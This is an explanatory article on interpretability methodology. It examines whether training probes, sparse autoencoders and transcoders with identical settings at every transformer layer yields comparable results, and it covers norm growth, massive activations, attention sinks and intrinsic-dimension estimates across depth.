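# Whether identical training settings make interpretability results comparable across the layers of a transformer

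## The question and the tools it concerns

A large language model predicts text by passing it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token (a word or piece of a word), every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Interpretability research tries to find out what those numbers represent. Researchers commonly train a small tool on each layer's activations, using the same settings each time, and plot the tool's score against depth. They then conclude from the curve that a property appears early in the model, peaks in the middle, or fades before the end. In doing so, they assume that identical settings give every layer the same test.

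Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared the layers of several models by scoring every layer's output on 32 tasks from a standard benchmark of text embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts). In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. They concluded that intermediate layers "can encode even richer representations". Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, report as conventional wisdom that information is typically richest in the middle layers, though the exact peak varies with the model and the property being measured.

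The scores behind such a curve come from a fixed procedure that is the same for every layer. For classification tasks, *MMTEB* (2025), a multilingual expansion of the benchmark, describes the procedure as sampling 8 to 16 texts per label, embedding them, and fitting a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) for at most 100 iterations.

The middle layers do not literally contain more information about the prompt than other layers. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different internal states in standard decoder-only transformers. The full set of states at any one layer therefore determines the prompt. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the prompt token by token, trying vocabulary items until one reproduces the observed state. If the label depends only on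 the text, then every layer holds all the information about the label that the text does. The theorem does not cover averages over token positions, which many layer sweeps use. For GPT-2, *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is difficult to compute efficiently.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had made a related point about image classifiers. No new information about the input enters a network partway through, so a later layer can hold at most as much information about the label as an earlier one. Yet linear classifiers did better on later layers, with their error in the ResNet-50 image model falling from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last. The later layers held the remaining information in a form that a linear classifier could use more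 easily.

The evidence supports only the weaker conclusion that a logistic regression fitted on a few examples can predict these labels most easily from the middle layers. Even this result reflects a difference between the layers only if 8 to 16 examples and 100 iterations bring the classifier about equally close to its best performance at every depth. Skean and colleagues do have some evidence that a layer sweep does not produce a middle peak by itself, since accuracy rose all the way to the final layers in four of the five image transformers they examined. But this doesn't show how much of the peak's height and position in language models comes from the settings.

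### The transformer layer and the residual stream

Most of this work relies on the description of the transformer that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At every token position the model keeps one vector of fixed dimension $d$, which is a few hundred in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned stand-in for the token. Each layer then changes it twice. An attention block brings in information from the vectors at other positions, and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network) computes something from the vector at its own position. Both blocks add their result to the vector that is already there. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, layer $l$ does this to the vector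 at position $t$:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x^{(l,t)};\, x^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The sum runs over the layer's attention heads, which work in parallel and use information from positions up to and including $t$. Some models, such as the Pythia family common in interpretability experiments, feed the attention and MLP blocks the same input instead of running them one after the other.

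The running vector $x$ is the residual stream. Substituting each layer's equations into the next shows that its value at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far. Each layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, so neighbouring layers share much of their content.

The stream also has the same number of coordinates at every layer, which makes reusing one group of settings seem natural, but in most current models its vectors grow longer with depth. The model uses layer normalisation to rescale the vector before each block processes it. A tool trained on the raw stream gets no such rescaling unless the researcher adds it.

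A researcher can attach a tool at other points too. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), for instance, reads the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a labelled property from one layer's activations. The linear probe of Alain and Bengio takes an activation $h$ and computes

$$f(h) = \text{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

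where softmax turns the result into a probability for each label. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ on labelled examples and leaves the model itself alone. Probe accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly, and it means little without the chance level beside it.

Alain and Bengio assumed that each probe is at its optimum, so that its error reflects the best a linear classifier can do at that layer. The assumption is reasonable because the training problem is convex, so a probe cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. In practice, though, training may stop before the probe reaches the optimum. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) trains every layer's probe for 50 epochs with no early stopping and no penalty on the weights. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) uses a small penalty and at most 200 iterations. With 8 to 16 examples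 per label in hundreds of dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the training examples perfectly. Many boundaries then fit the training data equally well, and the penalty and the stopping rule determine which one the probe learns.

The differences between layers in a sweep can also be small. Dimofte and colleagues trained probes to predict the next move of a language model navigating a grid. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, accuracy barely changed between layers 11 and 20, and the best layer beat layer 15 by less than two percentage points. Modest changes of recipe might move such a peak. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which probes for the number of tokens a model still has to write, found that error fell through the middle of the network and then levelled off. Earlier work had identified layers 8 to 15 as the most informative, but the newer paper describes the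 location as "dependent on the setup".

High probe accuracy also does not show that the model uses the property. Dimofte and colleagues therefore treat accuracy as a measure of what a probe can decode and make no causal claim.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Probes need labels, so they find only what the researcher already thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs none. The motivation is the superposition hypothesis, on which a model represents more concepts than it has coordinates by giving each concept a direction in activation space and using few of these directions at a time. An SAE tries to recover the directions by rebuilding each activation from a small number of learned parts. The version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use as their baseline in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has an encoder and a decoder:

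$$z = \text{ReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder turns the activation $x$ into $n$ numbers, the latents, and the ReLU function sets every negative one to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The number of latents $n$ is the dictionary width. Training minimises

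$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by the sparsity coefficient $\lambda$. It pushes latents towards zero, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents active but increases the error.

Gao and colleagues prefer a different design, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero. It drops the penalty, so the loss is the squared error alone. The researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for the $\lambda$ that produces it.

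A similar case to the opening one involves SAEs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs on the residual stream, using a sparsity coefficient of 0.00086 and a width of twice the activation dimension at every layer. They had a language model describe each latent and scored how well the description predicted the latent's activity. The SAEs' advantage over older methods shrank with depth. By layer 4, they no longer outperformed independent component analysis, a classical way of finding directions, and in the final layer they did little better than the alternatives. The researchers suggested that SAEs might work less well in later layers, or that later concepts might be harder for an automatic method to describe. Because every layer had the same coefficient, the comparison cannot distinguish these explanations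 from a third, that 0.00086 pushed the SAEs toward sparsity with different strength at each depth.

A transcoder has the same two-part design and a different target. It takes the input of a layer's MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its latents describe a computation. Dunefsky and colleagues train it on

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. Here too a common practice is to fix the dimensions in advance: *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders that all have 163,840 latents.

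### How researchers score a sparse dictionary

Three scores recur. L0 is the average number of active latents per token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures error. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define it as

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

with $\bar{x}$ the mean activation. A value of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Papers often report one minus FVU as variance explained. The denominator belongs to the layer, so the same FVU at two layers can stand for very different absolute errors, and Delisle and Tan also compute a "content FVU" that leaves out the single direction of greatest variance.

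The remaining score measures how much worse the model predicts the next token when $\hat{x}$ replaces the real activation and the later layers run on it. For a transcoder, the prediction replaces the MLP output. Cunningham and colleagues substituted the reconstruction at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a very small model, and the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.47.

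This rise in loss depends less on the units of the activations than squared error does, but the same rise can look small or large depending on how it is reported. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by a common measure, which compares the rise with the one caused by setting the activation to zero. Yet the model with that dictionary inserted was about as good as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

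An SAE's dictionary can do well on one measure and badly on another, so careful studies report several. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) trains a separate SAE for each layer of a transformer that models patients' disease histories, and evaluates each SAE on reconstruction, sparsity and how well it preserves the model's computation.

### What counts as a setting

A setting is anything the researcher fixes before training the tool. The table gives the main ones, with values from published work.

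| Setting | Tool | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary width | SAE, transcoder | Delisle and Tan: four latents per activation dimension |
| Sparsity coefficient λ | SAE or transcoder with an L1 penalty | Cunningham and colleagues: 0.00086 |
| Active latents k | TopK SAE | Delisle and Tan: 64 |
| Learning rate | all | Delisle and Tan: 0.0003 |
| Token count | SAE, transcoder | Gao and colleagues: 40 billion for the largest dictionary |
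| Regularisation | probe | *Character Information in Language Models*: squared-weight penalty of 0.001 |
| Stopping rule | all | *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*: 50 epochs |

The list should also include any rescaling of the activations before training and the choice of token positions. In Dimofte and colleagues' experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, probes at positions picked by their method outperformed probes at random positions by 12 to 16 percentage points at every layer, far more than the difference between neighbouring layers.

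The settings also interact. Gao and colleagues found that the largest workable learning rate falls with the square root of the dictionary's width, and that the number of tokens needed for convergence grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6. Widening the dictionary at one layer without adjusting the other settings therefore changes how well trained it is. The effective width can also be smaller than the nominal width, because up to 90% of the latents in their experiments stopped activating entirely when no countermeasures were used.

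### Four meanings of a fair comparison

Alain and Bengio ran into this difficulty in the paper that introduced probes. Some layers of the Inception v3 image model have too many features for a probe to use them all practically, so they gave each probe 1,000 features chosen at random. That was a quarter of the features in a layer with 4,000, but only about 0.2% in a layer with 426,320. They saw "no simple 'fair' solution". The residual stream of a transformer has the same dimension at every layer, so that problem does not arise there, but what "fair" should mean is still unsettled, and researchers act on at least four different answers.

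The simplest approach is to use the same procedure for every layer. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* gives the usual rationale in a comparison of datasets, where using an identical method leaves the dataset as the only experimental variable. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) similarly applies one protocol to all layers, in response to the variety of measures in the literature. The rationale is weaker for layers than for datasets if the procedure itself behaves differently at different scales.

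Someone with that worry will want the same effective pressure at every layer. Suppose the activations at one layer are twice as long as at another but otherwise arranged the same way. Rebuilding them with the same relative accuracy doubles the L1 penalty but quadruples the squared error, so the same $\lambda$ exerts half the effective pressure. The obvious remedy is to rescale the activations. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* standardises every coordinate before fitting its probes with fixed specifications, and Gao and colleagues scale every activation to unit length. If activations at all layers already had the same length and were arranged the same way, an identical procedure would exert identical pressure without rescaling.

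Another approach is to vary the settings so that the results being compared are of the same quality. *Aligned Training* (2026) compares two ways of training SAEs only at matched L0. Applying this to layers would mean adjusting $\lambda$ at each depth until L0 agrees, and then comparing the error. Other measures can still differ at matched L0. For example, a TopK dictionary with 64 active latents at every layer has the same L0 throughout by construction, but its FVU can vary. Gao and colleagues also point out that a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily, and they call comparing error across widths "not a fair comparison". Probes have no L0 to match, and the nearest equivalent is to choose the settings that work best at each layer. Dimofte and colleagues describe a sweep that used cross-validation to choose the regularisation strength, layer and position separately for every target.

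Finally, fairness can mean using the same set of latents across layers, so that a researcher can follow one learned unit through the network without matching units from separate dictionaries. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) trained a crosscoder, a sparse model that uses a single set of latents to read from and rebuild several layers at once. They normalised the activations layer by layer before training and used one fixed sparsity coefficient.

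That one experiment combines a shared dictionary, rescaling and a uniform penalty. The four views are identical settings, identical settings after rescaling, settings chosen layer by layer, and one dictionary for all layers. They are patterns in what researchers do rather than declared schools of thought, and many papers adopt one in their methods section without arguing for it.

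## How activations change from the first layer to the last

Researchers disagree about how to compare layers but accept the same basic measurements. In most language models, activation vectors get longer with depth. In the middle layers, a single direction often accounts for most of their variance. The number of directions in which they vary locally usually rises and then falls across the layers.

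### Growth of the norm

GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, is the standard example of norm growth. Measurements from 2023 put the growth of its residual stream vectors at about 4.5% per layer, nearly constant from layer 5 to layer 41. Over all 48 layers, that rate would compound to

$$1.045^{48} \approx 8.3.$$

A vector near the output is about eight times as long as one near the input, and its squared length is nearly seventy times as large. These figures exclude the first token position, where the norm changes very differently across layers.

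The usual explanation starts from layer normalisation. A common version, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write without its learned scale factors, is

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}.$$

Because the residual stream is normalised before each block reads it, the block receives the stream's direction but not its length. To delete what an earlier layer wrote, the block would have to write the exact negative, and its input doesn't show how large that negative should be. Writing new content at a larger size is easier, because the next normalisation then shrinks the old content's share. If every layer does this, the stream's norm grows by a steady percentage per layer.

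The weights of GPT-2 XL fit this account. When researchers fed random vectors of a fixed size into its MLP blocks, the outputs grew across layers 30 to 43 at about the same rate as they do with real inputs, so at least part of the growth comes from the weights rather than the inputs. This shows how the growth happens, but the explanation for why training favours it is still a hypothesis.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) expresses a similar idea as a calculation. If $L$ layers have each added an independent random vector of length 1, the expected squared length of their sum is $L$, so the next layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt{L}$ to overwrite what is there. Real layers can write much less than that. An output at right angles to the stream lengthens the stream by 4.5% if it is about 30% as long, while an output in the same direction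 as the stream needs to be only 4.5% as long.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, trace the growth to where the normalisation sits. Most current models use pre-layer normalisation, which rescales the input to each block and leaves the running sum alone. The paper's abstract says that the variance then grows exponentially with depth. Its lemma is weaker. Assuming independent, normally distributed activations and weights, it bounds the variance at layer $L$ only between linear and exponential growth:

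$$\Theta(L) \le \sigma^2_{x_L} \le \Theta(\exp(L)).$$

The product formula behind these bounds multiplies the variance, $\sigma^2$, by about $1 + 1/\sigma$ at each layer. This adds roughly $\sigma$ to the variance each time, so the variance grows quadratically with depth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth using different approximations.

The shape of the growth curve matters for comparing layers, even when the total growth is similar. If variance grows linearly from one unit, the norm after 48 layers is $\sqrt{48} \approx 6.9$, not far from GPT-2 XL's 8.3. Halfway through, however, linear variance gives a norm of 4.9, while steady growth of 4.5% per layer gives 2.9. With linear variance, the biggest relative differences between neighbouring layers would come early, whereas steady growth would spread them evenly.

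If a block's output stays the same size while the stream grows, each layer also changes the stream's direction less than the one before. Sun, Song and colleagues found that in Llama 2 13B the angle between the vectors at neighbouring layers was close to zero over the final third of the network. Removing single deep layers from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 models often made little difference to scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. They also trained two small models that differed only in where the normalisation sat. Deep layers mattered little with pre-layer normalisation and much more when the normalisation came after each block, which is good evidence that the placement causes the difference. Where the angle between neighbouring deep layers is close to zero, tools trained on those layers may be reading almost the same directions at different lengths.

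Block outputs can grow with depth. In GPT-2 XL, they grow roughly in proportion to the residual stream, but *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports that their variance grows only moderately while the variance of the stream grows substantially. MLP outputs grew faster with depth than attention outputs. Scale therefore changes differently across layers for transcoders trained on MLP outputs than for SAEs trained on the residual stream, even in the same model.

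In some models, the activation norm does not grow smoothly. In GPT-2 small it grows faster than exponentially, and in some models from the research group EleutherAI it falls over part of the network. In Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, the vectors are already very long when they leave the embedding layer. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* that Gemma 7B's vectors for ordinary tokens get shorter toward the middle layers and longer again near the end. A correction that assumes a fixed growth rate would be wrong for such a model, so researchers have to measure the norm at each layer.

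### Newer residual connections

Some recent models change the residual stream itself. *LayerRoPE* (2026) divides attempts to limit norm growth into those that scale what enters or leaves the stream and those that replace the single stream with another structure.

Sun, Song and colleagues proposed multiplying the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. The norm still grows with this scaling, but more slowly. In their analysis, the scaling lowers the upper bound on the variance from exponential to slightly less than quadratic. It also visibly reduced the variance in a model with 130 million parameters.

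The developers of Beam went further. As the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains, they use sandwich normalisation, which rescales each block's output as well as its input. Even then the sum of the outputs grows with depth, so they also divide it by the square root of the number of blocks that have contributed. With $h_n$ as the output of block $n$, this amounts to

$$x_n = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}}\; x_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\; h_n.$$

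The division cancels the growth exactly if the outputs have equal length and are uncorrelated, but some growth remains if they partly point the same way.

Attention Residuals, a design from the team behind the Kimi models, drops the plain sum. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) gives the motive: as the sum grows, any one layer's share of it shrinks, which the Kimi team call dilution. In the notation of *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026), the input to layer $l$ becomes

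$$\hat{h}_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{i \to l}\, s_i,$$

where the $s_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers and the weights $\alpha$ come from a softmax. The weights are positive and add up to one, so $\hat{h}_l$ can never be longer than the longest vector in the mixture. The growth that comes merely from adding up more and more layers disappears.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a compromise that saves memory. The model groups eight attention and MLP modules into a block, adds their outputs in the ordinary way inside the block, and applies the learned weights between blocks, so the norm can still grow within a block. The design also makes "the residual stream at layer 20" ambiguous, since the phrase could mean either the mixture that the layer receives or the partial sum to which it adds its output.

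Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams and mix them between layers. The variant in *mHC* (2025) constrains the mixing so that the average signal strength across the streams stays constant, but this did not prevent every kind of growth. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that, in its four-stream model, the original scaling of what each layer writes back caused repeated amplification, and large outliers built up with depth. The developers changed the scaling to stop this.

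These designs can flatten the norm curve, but how flat it is in a given trained model depends on details such as how closely the block outputs align in direction. Most published layer comparisons are of models that use the plain sum, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama.

### Massive activations

A few activation vectors are far longer than the rest, which an average norm doesn't show. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a single activation massive if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. The largest value they report in Llama 2 7B is 2,622, against a median of 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations at one layer for a short prompt were massive. These were always in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

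Massive activations occur at fixed coordinates within each model, but their token positions differ between models. In GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token. In Mistral 7B and Phi-2, they also occur at punctuation and at some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". Excluding the first token from an interpretability tool's training data therefore removes all massive activations in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B, but only some of them in Mistral 7B and Phi-2.

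Most of these values appear abruptly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues located the blocks that create and remove them, counting each layer's attention and MLP blocks separately:

| Model | Number of blocks | Appear at block | Vanish at block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
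| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In all six models, huge activation values arise in the first fifth of the network and last almost to the end. An early MLP block writes them, and the residual stream carries them forward because later blocks add very little to the same coordinates. Near the output, one or more blocks write values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

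The MLP block can produce such large values because, for these tokens, its output in the affected coordinates is roughly a quadratic function of its input. The block strongly amplifies inputs that align with one trigger direction, and this direction is the same for all the affected coordinates, so they spike together. The first token reliably aligns with it because that token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every prompt. In the seven models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first.

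*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces the phenomenon to one layer, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in more than one stage. The size of these activations also depends on training. In a 7-billion-parameter model that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained themselves, switching off weight decay (a penalty on large weights) raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and made the model's predictions slightly worse.

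Despite their size, massive activations carry almost no information about the particular prompt. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero at the layer where they first appear in Llama 2 7B, average accuracy on a group of benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they instead replaced each one with its average over many texts, accuracy was 68.94%. The model relies on these values but uses them as constants. Because the values are so large, training a sparse dictionary on squared error still strongly favors reconstructing them.

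### The link to attention sinks

Massive activations usually occur at the same tokens as attention sinks, which are tokens that many attention heads attend to heavily regardless of their meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute the overlap to normalisation, which divides a vector by its length. When a few coordinates are enormous, this shrinks all the others to almost nothing. The normalised vectors are then nearly the same for every such token, so a head can learn to attend to these tokens by default.

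Evidence suggests that trained models rely on this route. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP block's contribution to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the massive activation did not form, and the share of heads using the first token as a sink fell from between 0.85 and 1 to zero. The timing is also consistent with this route. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) finds that massive activations appear two layers before the sinks in GPT-2, one layer before them in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama.

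Attention sinks can still form without massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with sandwich normalisation, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of sinks barely changed, from 46.0% to 44.7%. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites another training change that suppresses massive activations and leaves sinks in place. It also notes that massive activations don't form if the architecture supplies explicit bias parameters for attention. A researcher comparing layers therefore has to check for massive activations even if the model has normal attention sinks.

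### How one token can dominate the variance

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single very long vector forces one direction to dominate. Put the activations for a prompt into a matrix $X$ with one row per token, and let $x_0$ be the first token's vector. Write $M = \|x_0\|^2$ for its squared length and $R$ for the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of the matrix satisfies

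$$\sigma_1^2 = \max_{\|v\|=1} \|Xv\|^2.$$

Choosing $v$ to point along $x_0$ gives a lower bound. The first token contributes $M$, and the others contribute $\alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how far they line up with $x_0$. The total squared length is $M + R$, so the share belonging to the top direction is

$$p_1 \ge \frac{M + \alpha R}{M + R}.$$

If a prompt has one massive token and 1,000 ordinary ones, and the massive token's activation is 100 times as long as each of the others, then $M$ is ten times $R$. The top direction then holds at least 10/11, or 91%, of the total, even if no other activation has a component along the massive one.

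This share, $p_1$, differs slightly from the PC1 share $w_1$ because principal component analysis first subtracts the mean. The difference is negligible here, since one token in a thousand hardly moves the mean. Removing the massive token from the sample would make a very large difference.

The measured profiles follow the theory closely, and in Pythia 410M the bound is almost exact in the middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also measure the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few directions dominate. Across six models, layer-to-layer changes in this entropy and in the first token's norm correlated at about −0.9. Removing the massive activation from Llama 3 8B kept the entropy between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.02, which shows that the activation causes the drop.

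Near the output, the ratio of the first token's norm to the average norm of the ordinary tokens drops from over 1,000 to under 10, mainly because the ordinary tokens' norms grow. Their average starts to rise at around 40% to 60% of the network's depth and rises sharply at the end, while the first token's norm levels off or falls. The average norm, the first token's norm and the PC1 share therefore each change differently with depth, and dividing a whole layer by one number can correct only the overall scale.

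### Measuring intrinsic dimension

The PC1 share describes the overall spread of the activations. Intrinsic dimension is a local measure, the number of independent directions in which one can move from an activation vector and still find others nearby. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, a widely used estimator that needs only two distances per point.

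Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the distances from a point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the data locally fill $d$ dimensions, a ball of radius $r$ has volume $\omega_d r^d$, where $\omega_d$ is a constant. The volume out to the nearest neighbour, and the volume of the shell between the two neighbours, are

$$v_1 = \omega_d\, r_1^d, \qquad v_2 = \omega_d\,(r_2^d - r_1^d).$$

Assume that the density of points, $\rho$, is constant over this short range. Then $v_1$ and $v_2$ are independent, and both follow an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$. The probability that their ratio exceeds some number $s$ is

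$$P\!\left(\frac{v_2}{v_1} > s\right) = \int_0^\infty \rho e^{-\rho v}\, e^{-\rho s v}\, dv = \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

The density has dropped out. Now let $\mu = r_2/r_1$. The ratio of volumes equals $\mu^d - 1$, so setting $s = m^d - 1$ gives

$$P(\mu > m) = m^{-d}.$$

If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of $\mu$, taking logarithms leaves a straight line through the origin with slope $d$:

$$-\log(1 - F(\mu)) = d \,\log \mu.$$

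To use the result, a researcher computes $\mu$ for every point, sorts the values, estimates $F$ from their ranks and fits the line. Half of all points should have $\mu$ below $2^{1/d}$, which is 1.41 in two dimensions and only 1.05 in fourteen, so in high dimensions the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first.

Facco and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. Its estimate of the dimension was 14.09 for 2,500 points in a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a rolled-up two-dimensional sheet. For heavy-tailed data in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 because a few extreme ratios distorted the fit. Dropping the largest 10% of ratios raised that estimate to 22.16, and the researchers made dropping them the default.

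Because $\mu$ is a ratio of distances, multiplying every activation at a layer by the same number does not change the estimated intrinsic dimension. Uniform norm growth therefore cannot make the estimate vary across layers. Rescaling each coordinate separately, or each vector by its own length, can change the estimate.

### The rise and fall of intrinsic dimension

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations in five language models, each with 32 layers and 4,096 coordinates per activation. They took activations at the last token of 20-token passages and used GRIDE, a generalisation of TwoNN that can use more distant neighbours. Intrinsic dimension was in the tens at most. It was high from about layer 6 or 7 until layer 20 in four of the models, and from layer 17 to layer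 23 in the fifth, OPT-6.7B. A second, usually smaller peak followed near the output.

The main peak in intrinsic dimension depends on training and on meaningful input. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of the texts, intrinsic dimension stayed low in every layer. The peak was missing in an untrained Pythia model and grew during training. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same effect of training in an image transformer, whose profile was flat before training and had an early peak afterwards. In the paper's protein models, intrinsic dimension peaked at between 20 and 32, depending on model size, then fell to between 5 and 7 and rose again at the end.

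The location of the peak varies, and some models lack one. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) studied the last token of multiple-choice questions and found no peak in Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the dimension rose from 2.5 after the first attention block to 14 near layer 16, then dropped over the next three layers. Adding five worked examples to the prompt raised the peak to 16.5, and fine-tuning the model on the task raised it to 21.

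Newer measurements show the same rise and fall, but later in the network. In *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used TwoNN to measure intrinsic dimension in models with 3.4 and 8 billion parameters, whose MLP blocks consist of many small expert networks. Intrinsic dimension rose through the shallow layers, peaked in the middle-to-deep layers and declined gradually towards the output. This profile appeared early in training. Giving the experts in the deeper, higher-dimensional layers more capacity, while keeping total resource use the same, raised average benchmark scores by 0.6 and 0.9 points over the best design with uniform capacity. This suggests that the profile reflects something the models can use.

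The dimension estimator also has settings, including sample size and neighbourhood size. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a flat plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. With subsamples of about 1,000 points, the estimated dimension was 2. With more points, the nearest neighbours were so close together that the noise raised the estimate. So using the same sample size at every layer can mean measuring the layers at different scales. Cheng and colleagues chose the neighbourhood size separately for each layer by looking for a range where the estimate was stable, while Doimo and colleagues used 16 for all layers. The disagreement over identical settings therefore extends to the measurements that researchers use to describe the layers.

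### High local dimension beside one dominant component

Middle layers can have both their highest intrinsic dimension and a single direction that holds over 90% of the variance, partly because the studies measure these on different tokens. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues include the massive first token, which creates the dominant direction. Cheng and colleagues use only the last token of each passage.

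Both can also be true of the same sample. In the example above with 1,000 ordinary tokens, the massive token lies far from all the others. It determines the first principal component, but it is not the nearest neighbour of any other token, so removing it would not change the ordinary tokens' distance ratios.

One component can also dominate the variance without any outliers. A long, thin cloud of points with a standard deviation of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of 20 others would have $10{,}000/10{,}020$, or 99.8%, of its variance in the long direction. With enough points, each one has neighbours much closer than the width of the cloud, and these differ from it in all 21 directions, so TwoNN would give an answer near 21. Principal component analysis weights directions by how far the data spread along them, while a nearest-neighbour estimate counts every direction in which close neighbours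 differ appreciably. In such a layer, one direction dominates an SAE's squared error, but the many small ones may hold most of the content.

### Information at a layer and at a single position

None of these changes in geometry adds information about the input. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, makes this precise. Let $Y$ be a label that depends on the text $X$, and let $H_l$ be the model's full state at layer $l$, meaning the vectors at all token positions. The model computes each layer's state from the previous one, which gives a chain:

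$$Y \to X \to H_l \to H_{l+1}.$$

Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality says that

$$I(Y; H_{l+1}) \le I(Y; H_l).$$

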